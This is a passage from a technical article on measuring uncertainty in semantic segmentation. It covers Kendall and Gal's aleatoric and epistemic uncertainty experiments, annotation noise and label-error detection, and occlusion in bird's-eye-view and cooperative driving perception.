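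Pavlitska's group computed entropy and mutual information from the weighted predictions, and also from a plain average that included the combined output as an extra member. They also measured expert variance, the average squared distance between each expert's probability and the combined one, and gate entropy, which is high when the gate gives the experts nearly equal weights. Gate entropy was of little use for recognising unfamiliar scenes, because it was almost the same on a set of ambiguous road types missing from the training data as on familiar ones.

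Pavlitska et al. describe mixtures as an efficient alternative to ensembles but give no running times. Each of their experts is a complete segmentation network, and the formula uses a prediction from every expert, so two experts should take about as long to run as an ensemble of two, plus a little time for the gate. Other mixtures save time by placing the experts inside a single network's layers and activating only some of them for each input. Running only the preferred expert in Pavlitska's design would also save time, but there would be no second prediction to measure disagreement against.

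## What the 2017 road-scene experiment found

Kendall and Gal's experiment on CamVid is the source of the standard picture of the two maps, in which aleatoric uncertainty appears along outlines and epistemic uncertainty appears on whatever the network has not learned. They trained on 367 images and tested on 233, all of day or dusk scenes. They reduced each image to 480 by 360 pixels and used 11 classes instead of the original 32. Their network was a DenseNet, a design in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. It had 103 layers and 9.4 million parameters, according to their conference poster. Dropout after every convolutional layer switched off each unit with a probability of 0.2, and they ran each test image through the network 50 times.

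The 2017 experiment compared four versions of the network: a plain one, one with learned noise on the logits to produce the aleatoric map, one with dropout passes to produce the epistemic map, and one with both.

### The figure and the missed footpath

The paper's opening figure shows three CamVid scenes, each with the photograph, the human labels, the network's labels, and maps of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is high along object boundaries and on distant objects, while epistemic uncertainty is high on pixels that are hard to classify.

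In the third scene the network fails to segment the footpath, which is bright on the epistemic map but not on the aleatoric one. Presumably each dropout pass gave a confident prediction there but the predictions differed, as they did for the four models on the unfamiliar paving in the earlier example.

In the caption of the final version, Kendall and Gal write that the network missed the footpath "due to" increased epistemic uncertainty. A bright patch on the uncertainty map can signal the failure but cannot have caused it, because the program computes the map from the same passes that produced the wrong label. Their wording in the version submitted for review, "the corresponding increased epistemic uncertainty", was more accurate.

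Kendall's doctoral thesis, from the same year, gives some indirect support for attributing the poor footpath segmentation to a lack of data. An earlier network, SegNet, also segmented CamVid's footpaths poorly. Kendall attributes this to their varied size and texture, which a small training set cannot cover, but he also suggests that the network may have used too small an area of the image to group a footpath's pixels together. After training on 3,433 images from several datasets, SegNet segmented footpaths smoothly. More data should have this effect if the uncertainty is epistemic, but the comparison involves a different network and covers its predicted labels, not its uncertainty maps.

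### Small gains in accuracy

Kendall and Gal also tested the four versions on NYUv2, a set of 1,449 indoor photographs with 40 classes, using a different base network. The calibration figures in the last column come from Kendall's thesis.

| Version | CamVid mIoU | NYUv2 mIoU | CamVid calibration error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 67.1% | 36.5% | 0.00501 |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 67.4% | 37.1% | 0.00272 |
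| With epistemic uncertainty | 67.2% | 36.7% | 0.00700 |
| With both | 67.5% | 37.3% | 0.00214 |

The total gain on CamVid is 0.4 percentage points, and dropout sampling alone achieved 0.1. Kendall and Gal call the improvement notable, and 67.5% was the best published score on CamVid at the time. However, their plain DenseNet scored 0.2 points more than the original implementation of the same design, so coding and training details can shift the score by about as much as modelling uncertainty did. With only one score per version, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain a second training run would reproduce.

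The gains in depth estimation were larger but less consistent. On Make3D, a dataset of photographs with laser-measured depths, the average error relative to the true depth fell from 0.167 to 0.149 with aleatoric uncertainty and to 0.162 with epistemic uncertainty. With both, the relative error was also 0.149, but the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose from 3.92 to 4.08. On the NYUv2 depth data, the relative error fell from 0.117 to 0.112 with aleatoric uncertainty, 0.114 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.110 with both.

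Kendall and Gal infer from the CamVid scores that aleatoric uncertainty matters more for this task, and that epistemic uncertainty "can be mostly explained away in this large data setting". CamVid is an odd example of a large dataset. Its 367 training images contain about 63 million pixels, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and the labelled frames all come from about ten minutes of video. Kendall's thesis calls the dataset small. In 2015, Kendall and colleagues also called it one of the smaller datasets, and gave that as the reason dropout sampling helped so much on it.

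The 2017 results suggest that plenty of epistemic uncertainty remained. When Kendall and Gal trained on all of the CamVid training set instead of half, the mIoU rose from 62.9% to 67.5%, more than ten times the gain from modelling both uncertainties. A network that still benefits so much from extra images has not learned all it could from data of this kind. Averaging dropout passes may add little accuracy because the average usually leaves the top class unchanged. A reviewer of Kendall and Gal's paper also objected that a large dataset can still contain few examples of its rare classes.

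The calibration results favour aleatoric uncertainty more clearly. Taking the square roots of the errors in the table gives typical gaps between predicted probability and accuracy of about 7 percentage points for the plain network, 5 with aleatoric uncertainty, 8 with epistemic uncertainty (dropout sampling) and 5 with both. Dropout sampling alone therefore made calibration worse on CamVid, although the caption to these plots describes all three additions as improving it.

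### When a network models only one uncertainty

Kendall and Gal tested whether high uncertainty indicated errors by discarding the pixels above an uncertainty threshold and measuring precision on the rest, at a range of thresholds. They did this for two networks, one with only the aleatoric estimate and one with only the epistemic estimate. For both, precision fell steadily as they raised the threshold to include less certain pixels, and the two curves were very similar.

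They conclude that each uncertainty, when modeled alone, ranks pixels in much the same way and partly compensates for the missing one. The 2015 results of Kendall and colleagues are consistent with this. Their network produced only the dropout map, but that map was bright at class boundaries and on distant or occluded objects, where the 2017 figure shows aleatoric uncertainty. It was also bright on cyclists, who look like pedestrians.

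That dropout map separated reliable pixels from unreliable ones well. The network labelled 86.7% of all CamVid test pixels correctly, but 98.5% of the more confident half and 99.7% of the most confident tenth. Average uncertainty was highest for rare classes such as signs and cyclists. The class averages cannot show whether this is because these classes had little training data or because their objects are small, which puts a large share of their pixels near a boundary.

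The similar precision curves show that the two estimates were about equally useful for finding errors on familiar scenes. Kendall restricts this result to "examples similar to the training dataset". The two maps may still rank pixels differently. If a network makes 100 errors, 50 along kerbs and 50 on a footpath, one map could give high uncertainty to the kerb errors and the other to the footpath errors, and the curves could still coincide. Since the aleatoric estimate needs only one pass, the 50 dropout passes are worth the extra computation only if they offer some other benefit, most obviously on unfamiliar scenes.

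### More training data, and unrelated images

Varying the amount of training data tests the two definitions most directly, because it should affect only the epistemic estimate. Kendall and Gal trained the combined network on a quarter, a half and all of the CamVid training set. They also ran the first and last of these networks on the indoor images of NYUv2. The table gives averages over all test pixels.

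| Training data | Test data | mIoU | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic logit variance (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Epistemic uncertainty fell at each step as the CamVid training data grew from a quarter of the set to half and then to all of it, for a total drop of 31%. Aleatoric uncertainty showed no such trend. It rose by 47% between the quarter and the half, then fell back with the full set, though Kendall and Gal describe it as relatively constant. Because that rise is proportionally larger than the whole epistemic decline, the decline's steady direction is better evidence than its size.

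Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were higher on indoor scenes than on road scenes, but epistemic uncertainty rose more. For the network trained on all of CamVid, aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 on road scenes to 0.264 on indoor scenes, a factor of 2.4, while epistemic variance rose by a factor of 8.7. With a quarter of the training data, the factors were 2.3 and 5.6. These results contradict Kendall and Gal's claim that aleatoric uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples". They also contradict a slide in Kendall's March 2017 talk, *Geometry and Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, where he wrote that it "remains constant".

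There is no obvious reason why Kendall and Gal's entropy should have stayed the same. Training on road images does not determine the entropy for a photograph of a sofa. Like the cow in the earlier Cityscapes example, a sofa belongs to none of the listed classes. If the network divides its probability among several of them, the entropy rises because the object is unfamiliar, even if the photograph is clear.

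Even so, 0.264 is low for a network used outside the setting it was trained for. With 11 classes, the maximum entropy is 2.40. If only two classes shared a pixel's probability, an entropy of 0.111 would correspond to a split of about 98 to 2, and 0.264 to about 93 to 7. On average, then, the aleatoric map would have shown little sign that the network was labelling furniture as parts of a street.

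The two growth factors are hard to compare because the measures have different scales. Entropy has a maximum, while logit variance is unbounded and grows with the square of the spread, so an 8.7-fold rise in variance means the logits varied about three times as widely. Logit variance can also rise without any disagreement about the class. If one dropout pass adds 5 to every logit of a pixel, the variance increases but the softmax probabilities don't change. Mutual information would have excluded this effect. The averages also don't show how much the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar pixels overlap, which determines how well a threshold could separate them.

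The depth results fit the claim better. Here the networks learned from Make3D, and NYUv2 again served as the unrelated test set.

| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

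Quadrupling the training data reduced epistemic variance on Make3D by 64% and changed aleatoric variance by less than 10%. Testing on indoor images instead of Make3D raised epistemic variance by a factor of 1.8 for the network trained on all the data and 1.9 for the one trained on a quarter of it. Aleatoric variance fell slightly for the fully trained network and by 23% for the other.

One reviewer asked why Kendall and Gal's measured aleatoric uncertainty fell on unrelated images in one task and about doubled in the other. Another accepted that the experiments had confirmed the claim. Kendall and Gal repeated the claim without qualification on their poster.

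Distance may be part of the explanation. Kendall and Gal observed that aleatoric uncertainty about depth is greater for distant points. They scored Make3D's outdoor scenes out to 70 metres, whereas the far wall of a room is usually less than ten metres away. If the aleatoric estimate measured only the difficulty of the image, aleatoric variance should therefore drop sharply indoors. It dropped by just 5% for the fully trained network, possibly because the unfamiliar scenes also increased it. In that case, even the depth figures would not show that the aleatoric estimate is unaffected by unfamiliar data.

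## Label noise and the bright lines at object boundaries

The bright outlines on aleatoric maps may come partly from the training labels, because two people who trace the same kerb rarely mark exactly the same pixels. *Calibrated Adversarial Refinement for Stochastic Semantic Segmentation* (2020) attributes the bright edges on its Cityscapes maps to such inconsistency, which it describes as common on pixels that are hard to segment.

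### How shifted outlines produce a ridge

For example, a row of pixels might run from road on the left, across a kerb, to pavement on the right, with the kerb's true position between pixels 5 and 6. In this example, annotators would place the kerb there or one or two pixels too far to either side, with all five positions equally likely.

| Pixel | Share of outlines that make it road | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
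| 3 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.500 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.673 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.673 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0% | 0 |

Most training images have only one outline, so no single kerb reveals the disagreement. But the training set contains thousands of similar kerbs, and nothing in an image shows which way its annotator slipped. Among all the pixels that look like pixel 5, about 60% have the label road. If the network gives them a probability *q* of being road, its average loss is

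$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

A confident prediction of *q* = 0.99 gives an average loss of 1.85. The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it is 0.673, the same as the entropy in the table. Training therefore pushes the network towards a mixture of the two classes, and the aleatoric map shows a ridge four pixels wide.

As with the kerb pixel in the earlier four-model example, the members of an ensemble should agree on the mixture of labels, so the ridge appears only on the aleatoric map. Training on another thousand kerbs with equally imprecise outlines would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the pixel's label.

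The width of the ridge depends on how far the annotators' lines stray, not on the object's size. In this example, two uncertain pixels lie inside each edge, making four across the object. That is 10% of the width of a pedestrian 40 pixels across, but the full width of a lamp post four pixels across. Distant objects also span few pixels, so outline noise could explain some of their aleatoric uncertainty as well.

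*ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty estimates, uses a similar case with artificial images. Three simulated annotators draw different outlines around a sphere with a blurred edge. The smallest outline is a tenth the size of the largest, and the third is halfway between them. One or two of the three annotators include each pixel in the disputed band, so the entropy should be 0.637 there and zero everywhere else. The test images are made the same way as the training images, so a fully trained network should have no epistemic uncertainty about them.

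### Disputed classes and consistent mistakes

Disagreement about an object's class affects all of its pixels. If half the annotators call large pick-ups cars and the other half call them trucks, the best prediction is an even split over the whole vehicle. The map then shows a filled shape with an entropy of 0.693. Overlooked objects can have the same effect. If annotators miss one in ten distant pedestrians at random, the best prediction for a similar figure is a 0.9 probability of person, which gives an entropy of 0.33 across its whole area. Randomly flipping pixel labels, which some researchers do to test aleatoric estimates, would instead raise the entropy throughout the image.

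A mistake that every annotator makes does not show up on either map. If all of them draw the kerb two pixels too far into the road, pixels 4 and 5 are always labelled pavement. The network can then learn to predict pavement there with a probability close to 1, so both maps stay dark even though the prediction is wrong.

Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024), in *Sfumato Supervision*, measured how much more consistent errors reduce accuracy than random ones. They trained networks to outline individual objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, using training outlines they had altered. Shrinking every outline cut the score for boundary accuracy from 17.10 to 8.59 out of 100, and enlarging every outline cut it to 8.63. Choosing at random whether to shrink or enlarge each one cut it only to 15.29. Random errors largely cancel out because the most likely position of the edge stays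 near the true one, whereas a consistent error moves it. The experiment did not measure uncertainty maps, but it shows that consistent errors can reduce accuracy more than random ones, even though they should be less visible in those maps.

Consistent mistakes are also hard to spot because the test labels may contain them too. Kimhi and colleagues trained one network on the original COCO outlines and another on labels based on LVIS, a separate and more careful annotation of the same photographs. Each network scored higher than the other when tested against the kind of labels it was trained on, by 30.89 to 30.45 on the LVIS-based labels and by 29.83 to 28.31 on the original COCO labels.

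### How much annotators disagree

The 96% agreement for Cityscapes, measured on 30 images, rose to 98% when Cordts and colleagues excluded pixels that either annotator had marked void. About half of the disagreement therefore involved a void label. Training ignores void pixels, so the network gets no label for many of the places where annotators were least sure.

The remaining 2% is about 41 pixels in a row of 2,048. Two annotators who shift their lines as in the kerb example would disagree on an average of 1.6 pixels per boundary, so these shifts alone would account for the 2% if a row crossed about 26 class boundaries. A row could cross that many in a crowded street, but the percentage doesn't measure how much of the disagreement lies along outlines.

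*Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) separates the causes of label noise. A single expert labelled the dataset's 25,000 indoor and outdoor images, and six months later labelled 61 of them again. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times. Differences in outlines affected 5.7% of pixels, differences in naming 6.0%, and objects missing from one version 5.9%.

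The medians are 4.8%, 0.3% and 2.6%, so a typical image had some disagreement about outlines but hardly any about names. A few images with large renamed regions raised the naming average. In one, the expert called the same area "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. This fits the expected pattern of thin ridges in most images and occasional large patches. The expert had to name objects from an open-ended list that grew to 3,169 labels, while Cityscapes has 30 classes, so the lower overall agreement doesn't mean the expert was less careful than the Cityscapes annotators.

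Kimhi and colleagues compared 57,962 pairs of outlines, one from COCO and one from LVIS, that gave the same object the same class. The average IoU was 0.823 for whole objects and 0.730 for a narrow band along their boundaries. Large objects had a whole-object IoU of 0.879 but a boundary IoU of only 0.632, because their large interiors overlap even when their edges are poorly drawn. COCO outlines typically had fewer than half as many corner points as the LVIS ones. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from simplified polygons, which cut across fine detail in a fairly predictable way and need not produce a bright line in the uncertainty map.

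### Disagreement as visibility falls

In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in five underwater scenes, each photographed in clear, moderately cloudy and very cloudy water. They used the outlines drawn on the clear images as the reference.

Volunteers disagreed even in clear water, for example about whether to leave out the hole in a mug's handle. About a third of them traced a sample object meticulously when it was clearly visible. Fewer did so in moderately cloudy water, and in very cloudy water they rarely drew precise outlines, and only for the most conspicuous objects. Moderate cloudiness also led some people to outline bright spots on one rock as separate objects.

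Combining all the volunteers' outlines recovered every object in the clear images. It helped less in cloudy water, because most volunteers missed the same distant objects. If a network were trained on these labels, poor visibility would widen the ridges and also make the labels consistently wrong wherever nearly everyone missed an object. The network could then learn to predict with confidence that nothing was there.

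Volunteers who had first seen a clear view agreed with each other more on the cloudy underwater images and outlined them more accurately. The annotators of ACDC, a driving dataset recorded in bad conditions, had similar help from views of the same places in normal conditions. The volunteers were mostly untrained and had deliberately vague instructions, so they probably disagreed more than professional annotators working on foggy streets would.

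### Confident predictions that contradict a label

A network can reveal an annotation error if enough of the other labels are right. Suppose an annotator overlooked a cyclist and left the area labelled road. A network trained on thousands of correctly labelled cyclists might give those pixels a probability of 0.98 for cyclist and 0.01 for road, so the loss for the label road is 4.6. At pixel 5 in the kerb example, the label pavement has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.92. Ordinary variation in outlines explains the disagreement between label and prediction at the kerb, but the much higher loss on the cyclist suggests a missing label.

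*Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (Rottmann and Reese, 2022) describes a search for label errors that compares whole connected regions, because uncertainty at object edges makes a pixel-by-pixel search difficult. A second classifier uses each predicted region's shape and average uncertainty to estimate the probability that the prediction is correct. If this probability is high but no label of the same class overlaps the region, a person checks it.

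In one test, 166 object labels were deleted from Cityscapes images. Checking every predicted region without a matching label found 127 of the deleted objects, with 2,117 false alarms. Checking only the regions that the classifier rated as probably correct found 96, with 170 false alarms. Some of the false alarms were real errors in the original labels.

Rottmann and Reese then searched the unaltered dataset. They reviewed the 200 most suspicious regions in each of the training and validation sets and confirmed 115 and 106 errors respectively. The total is 221, although their text gives 231. They counted only the cases they had no doubt about and checked only the top 200 in each set, so the figures are a minimum.

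The method finds fewer label errors if the network was trained on labels with similar errors. Of 746 deleted labels, it found 453 using a network trained on intact labels, but only 340 when the training labels had deletions at the same rate. The second network had presumably learned to reproduce some of the omissions, so its predictions contradicted fewer of them.

Shifted outlines are much harder to detect than missing or wrongly named objects. Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, introduced all three kinds of error into simulated street scenes and ranked the images by how little probability the network assigned to their labels. They measured the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 to 0.3 here for a random one. It scored 0.996 for swapped classes, 0.888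 for missing labels and 0.545 for shifted outlines. They also applied the method to Cityscapes and found images in which annotators had left road, sky, a car or a pavement unlabelled.

A shifted outline is hard to detect because the network is already uncertain near object boundaries. Kimhi and colleagues tested a detector that uses the loss near the outline, set to catch 80% of faulty outlines. At that setting, it also flagged 28.5% of valid but uncertain edges with artificial errors, and 69.3% with real COCO annotations.

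More recent work has found many more errors in Cityscapes. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on labels they had damaged by deleting objects, changing their classes and adding nonexistent ones. They identified 459 real errors and released a corrected version of the dataset's labels.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated objects with boxes instead of pixel outlines and had at least 11 people judge the class of each one. Compared with the new annotations, the original Cityscapes boxes missed 5,249 objects, while 2,385 boxes were badly placed and 85 had the wrong class. Many of the missing objects were small, and only 2,229 were both at least 40 pixels high and largely agreed on by annotators. Error detectors that had performed well on planted errors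 performed poorly on the real ones, so automated searches probably undercount label errors.

### How much of the ridge comes from the network

A network can produce a bright line at a boundary even if every annotated outline is perfect. Many segmentation networks shrink the image, make a coarse prediction and then enlarge it to full size. Suppose a network makes one prediction for every eight pixels and the kerb lies midway between two of them. On the road side, the logit for road is 6 higher than the logit for pavement, which gives road a probability of 0.998. On the pavement side, it is 6 lower. If the network interpolates linearly between the two predictions, the difference reaches zero at the kerb, so entropy rises there much as it does when annotators are inconsistent.

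| Distance from the kerb | Entropy from shifted outlines | Entropy from the coarse grid |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.673 | 0.63 |
| Second pixel | 0.500 | 0.31 |
| Third pixel | 0 | 0.11 |
| Fourth pixel | 0 | 0.03 |

The real effect depends on the network's design and on how large it makes the logits. Cordts and colleagues measured how resolution affects accuracy by shrinking the correct Cityscapes labels and enlarging them again. Shrinking them by a factor of 2 hardly changed the IoU, but a factor of 64 reduced it to about the level of the best networks in 2016. Those networks typically worked with labels or images shrunk by a factor of 2 or 4, although some also predicted on a grid 8, 16 or 32 times coarser than the input.

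Kimhi and colleagues found high uncertainty even at outlines they had not damaged. Their network predicts each object's shape on a grid of 28 by 28 cells, so each cell is ten pixels wide for an object 280 pixels wide. The average loss along undamaged outlines was 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.693 a network would get by giving both sides a probability of 0.5. Damaged outlines had a loss of 0.93 to 1.03. Some of the undamaged outlines may have been inaccurate already, so the coarse grid may not explain all of the 0.72.

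The members of an ensemble normally share the same grid, so they would all be uncertain in the same places. This uncertainty would appear on the aleatoric map even though a network with a finer grid could remove it. Bright edges in Cityscapes are therefore weak evidence of inconsistent annotation on their own. A better test would be to train the same network on simulated scenes with exact outlines and see how much of the uncertainty at the edges remains.

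### Whether label noise is irreducible

Labelling the same images again can reduce label noise, even though textbooks often define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. If 11 annotators each outlined the kerb in the earlier example and the final label used the average of their outlines, the errors would mostly cancel. The ridge would shrink from four pixels to two, with an entropy of about 0.37 on each instead of 0.673. The uncertainty therefore counts as irreducible only if the labelling procedure stays fixed, along with the sensor and the list of classes.

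*Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of task. In the first, there is one well-defined outline, and annotators may deviate from it through bias or error. In the second, the correct outline is inaccessible or people hold different opinions about it. A kerb in good light belongs to the first kind, so careful relabelling should remove most of the doubt about it, while a kerb under snow belongs to the second. The dispute over pick-ups differs from both because a written rule could settle it without more information about the vehicle. Zhou and colleagues likewise expect precise terminology to reduce naming errors, though they note that this gets harder as the vocabulary grows.

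The labelling procedure can also create uncertainty unrelated to the scene. *That Label's Got Style* (2023) warns that annotations may differ systematically because annotators used different tools or instructions. If one contractor traces every bicycle wheel and another draws a rough polygon around the whole bicycle, a network trained on both will be uncertain about the gaps between the spokes. This uncertainty comes from not knowing which contractor would have labelled the image, and it would disappear if both followed the same instructions.

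Expert reviewers found that the original boxes missed 11.1% of the visible objects in the 500 Cityscapes validation images, while the boxes from the 2026 re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues missed 3.8%. For each object, the new dataset also records the proportion of annotators who chose each class, so that training and testing can account for the remaining disagreement.

Automatic correction has been less successful. When Kimhi and colleagues used a network to repair suspicious COCO outlines, the average boundary IoU with LVIS rose only from 70.8% to 71.5%, and 38.6% of the edits made an outline worse. Human relabelling is slow: a fine annotation of one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, including quality control, so making 11 annotations of each of the 5,000 images would take over 82,000 hours.

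Relabelling can only recover what is visible in the photograph. The volunteers who labelled the underwater photographs could not outline objects hidden by cloudy water, and combining their answers did not recover those objects.

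## Occlusion, glare and darkness: information missing from the image

If a photograph did not record the information needed to determine a pixel's class, careful relabelling cannot settle it. In the blog post *Bayesian deep learning for safe AI*, Kendall gives two examples that matter for driving: occlusion, because cameras cannot see through objects, and over-exposed regions of an image. He classes the uncertainty from both as aleatoric. *Sources of Uncertainty* (2024), a post about outdoor robotics, adds fog, darkness, distant objects that span too few pixels, and rain, snow or smudges on the lens.

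A more precise camera can resolve a distant road sign, but it cannot show the ground behind a van. Kendall's blog post states more generally that the uncertainty disappears if one can observe all the variables that determine the answer. For the ground behind a van, this requires a view from another position.

### Partly hidden objects in the camera's view

In a camera-view map, occlusion raises uncertainty along the edge where a near object covers a far one. A pixel there can collect light from both, perhaps 60% from a van and 40% from the pavement behind it, but it can have only one label. The effect is usually about a pixel wide and falls on the same ridge of uncertainty that imprecise label outlines produce, so a reader cannot tell the two apart from the map alone.

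A partly hidden object can be uncertain over its whole visible area. Cityscapes, for example, has separate classes for people on foot and riders. If a parked car hides a figure from the waist down, it may also hide the bicycle that would distinguish a rider from a person on foot. If 30% of the training figures that look like this are riders, the best prediction is 0.7 for person and 0.3 for rider, which gives every pixel of the head and shoulders an entropy of 0.61.

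Edges cause more trouble for a network that estimates depth. If a pixel on the van's outline is equally likely to show the van at 10 metres or a wall at 40, the average depth is 25 metres, where there is nothing, and the standard deviation is 15 metres.

A child standing entirely behind the van does not appear in the image. The pixels in front of her show the van, so labeling them as a vehicle with high confidence is correct. Camera-view segmentation labels only the surface visible at each pixel, so neither map can show uncertainty about the ground behind that surface. Even a perfect uncertainty map would give no warning of the child.

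### Giving hidden ground its own cells

Bird's-eye-view segmentation instead predicts what occupies each patch of ground. The network takes images from several cameras around the car, along with each camera's position, direction and lens properties, and fills in a grid seen from above. *Hyper-V2X* (Jagtap, Sadashivaiah and Festag, 2026) uses a grid covering 100 by 100 metres, with about 65,000 cells, each 39 centimetres wide. Every cell gets class probabilities, even if no camera can see it, so entropy and mutual information can also be calculated for every cell.

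Suppose a van 2 metres wide, 5 metres long and taller than the camera stands 10 metres ahead. It hides a strip of ground that widens from 3 metres at the far end of the van to 6 metres at a distance of 30 metres from the camera. This strip covers about 440 cells on the grid of Jagtap and colleagues but has no pixels in the camera image.

The network has to fill those cells from images that do not show them. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs that do this differently. Lift-Splat-Shoot estimates a distribution of depths for each image pixel, places the pixel's features at those depths and flattens everything onto the ground. If its depth estimates are good, the features stop at the van and the cells behind it receive almost none. Simple-BEV skips depth estimation and instead projects points above each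 cell into the camera images and collects the features found there. A point behind the van projects onto the van's own pixels, so its cell receives the van's features. Cross-View Transformer learns which parts of which images to use for each cell, without explicit geometry of this kind.

Later layers can combine these features with the surroundings, such as the line of a kerb that continues past the van. At best, they can learn how often such hidden cells turn out to be occupied. Suppose vehicles occupy 3% of the cells hidden behind parked vans and 0.1% of the cells that look like empty road. A perfectly calibrated network would give the hidden cells an entropy of 0.135 and the visible ones 0.008. The hidden cells' entropy is 17 times as high but still only about a fifth of the maximum for two classes, so a driving system that reacts only to high entropy would ignore them. Their entropy is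 low because vehicles are seldom there, which is much weaker evidence that the ground is clear than seeing it would be.

### How well the uncertainty finds errors on the ground

Yu and colleagues tested five ways of estimating uncertainty on the three network designs: softmax entropy, an "energy" score computed from the logits, an ensemble of three networks, ten dropout passes, and evidential networks. The data came from the CARLA driving simulator and two collections of real recordings, nuScenes and Lyft. They scored vehicles and drivable area but not pedestrians, so their grids could not have marked the child as a person either.

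The table gives some of their results for vehicles on nuScenes with Lift-Splat-Shoot. "Unfamiliar objects" are motorcycles. The last row is for an evidential network trained with bicycles as examples of things it should not recognise.

| Method | AUROC, errors | FPR@95, errors | AUROC, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.941 | 19.7% | 0.647 |
| Ensemble | 0.946 | 20.3% | 0.537 |
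| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 20.8% | 0.348 |
| Evidential | 0.873 | 22.5% | 0.518 |
| Evidential, trained with bicycles | 0.911 | 19.0% | 0.929 |

The AUROC for detecting errors is high, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.31 to 0.33 for these methods and stayed below 0.4 throughout the vehicle tests on nuScenes. The two scores differ so much because errors are rare on a grid that is mostly empty. If 100 of every 10,000 cells are wrong, a threshold that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 20% of the correct cells raises 1,980 false alarms, about 21 for each error caught.

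The larger weakness was in detecting unfamiliar motorcycles. Yu and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty in the ensemble and dropout networks as the variance between predictions. With dropout, a randomly chosen motorcycle cell had a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar cell only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training with bicycles raised the evidential network's AUROC to 0.929, but bicycles resemble motorcycles. When Yu's group made barriers the unfamiliar object and trained with traffic cones, other movable objects and motorcycles instead, the AUROC fell to 0.895 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.335 to 0.215.

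All of these scores pool hidden and visible cells, so most of the success at finding errors could come from the edges of vehicles in plain view. A direct test would score the cells behind obstacles separately and compare the predicted probability of a vehicle there with how often one was present.

### Borrowing another car's view

An oncoming car may have a clear view of the ground behind the van. In cooperative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data or processed results by radio, which is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. Sending raw images takes a lot of bandwidth, while sending only finished results loses detail. Jagtap and colleagues compromise by having each car convert its images into top-down features and send those. The receiving car shifts them into its own coordinates and merges them with its own features.

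The experiments used OPV2V, a dataset of 73 driving scenarios with two to seven connected cars in each. Every car has four cameras that together give a 360-degree view. The results below are IoU scores for vehicles.

| Method | Vehicle IoU |
|---|---|
| The car's own cameras only | 37.7% |
| Map Fusion, the weakest sharing method tested | 45.1% |
| CoBEVT, the sharing method on which Hyper-V2X builds | 60.4% |
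| Hyper-V2X | 61.4% |

CoBEVT achieves 22.7 of the 23.7 points gained, so nearly all of the improvement comes from sharing views rather than modelling uncertainty. The score covers every vehicle on the grid, including distant ones that were visible but small, so it does not measure the recovery of hidden vehicles alone. Sharing also helps only where another connected car has a clear line of sight, so it adds no information about the child if none of the cars can see her.

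Hyper-V2X adds uncertainty estimates with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a summary of the merged features and outputs a mean and a variance for each weight in the decoder, the final stage that produces the map. Hyper-V2X then draws ten sets of weights from these distributions and runs the decoder with each. Only the decoder varies, so all ten predictions start from the same merged features.

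Jagtap and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the variance between the ten predictions, averaged over the classes. Their aleatoric measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty in the standard split. For the unfamiliar paving in the earlier example, this entropy is 0.693, while the average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.056. The paving pixel would therefore be as bright on the aleatoric map as the ambiguous kerb. Its variance is also high, so disagreement between the predictions is enough to make a pixel bright on both maps.

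In the example scenes of Jagtap and colleagues, both maps are bright around vehicle outlines and in regions that the cameras captured incompletely or not at all. The maps are bright in the same places partly because of the formulas used to compute them. This shared brightness supports the claim that uncertainty rises in occluded places, but it gives little evidence of which kind of uncertainty rises there.

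Jagtap and colleagues' compression experiment comes closer to a test of missing information. They reduced the data each car shares from 524 kilobytes to 8 and retrained the network at each step. Vehicle IoU fell from 61.4% to 59.5%. The negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probabilities for the true class, rose from 0.505 to 0.550. In one scene, some vehicles the network had found with full data disappeared from the prediction at the highest compression, and both kinds of uncertainty increased around them. The researchers did not publish uncertainty values with and without sharing, which would have shown directly how much a second view reduces uncertainty.

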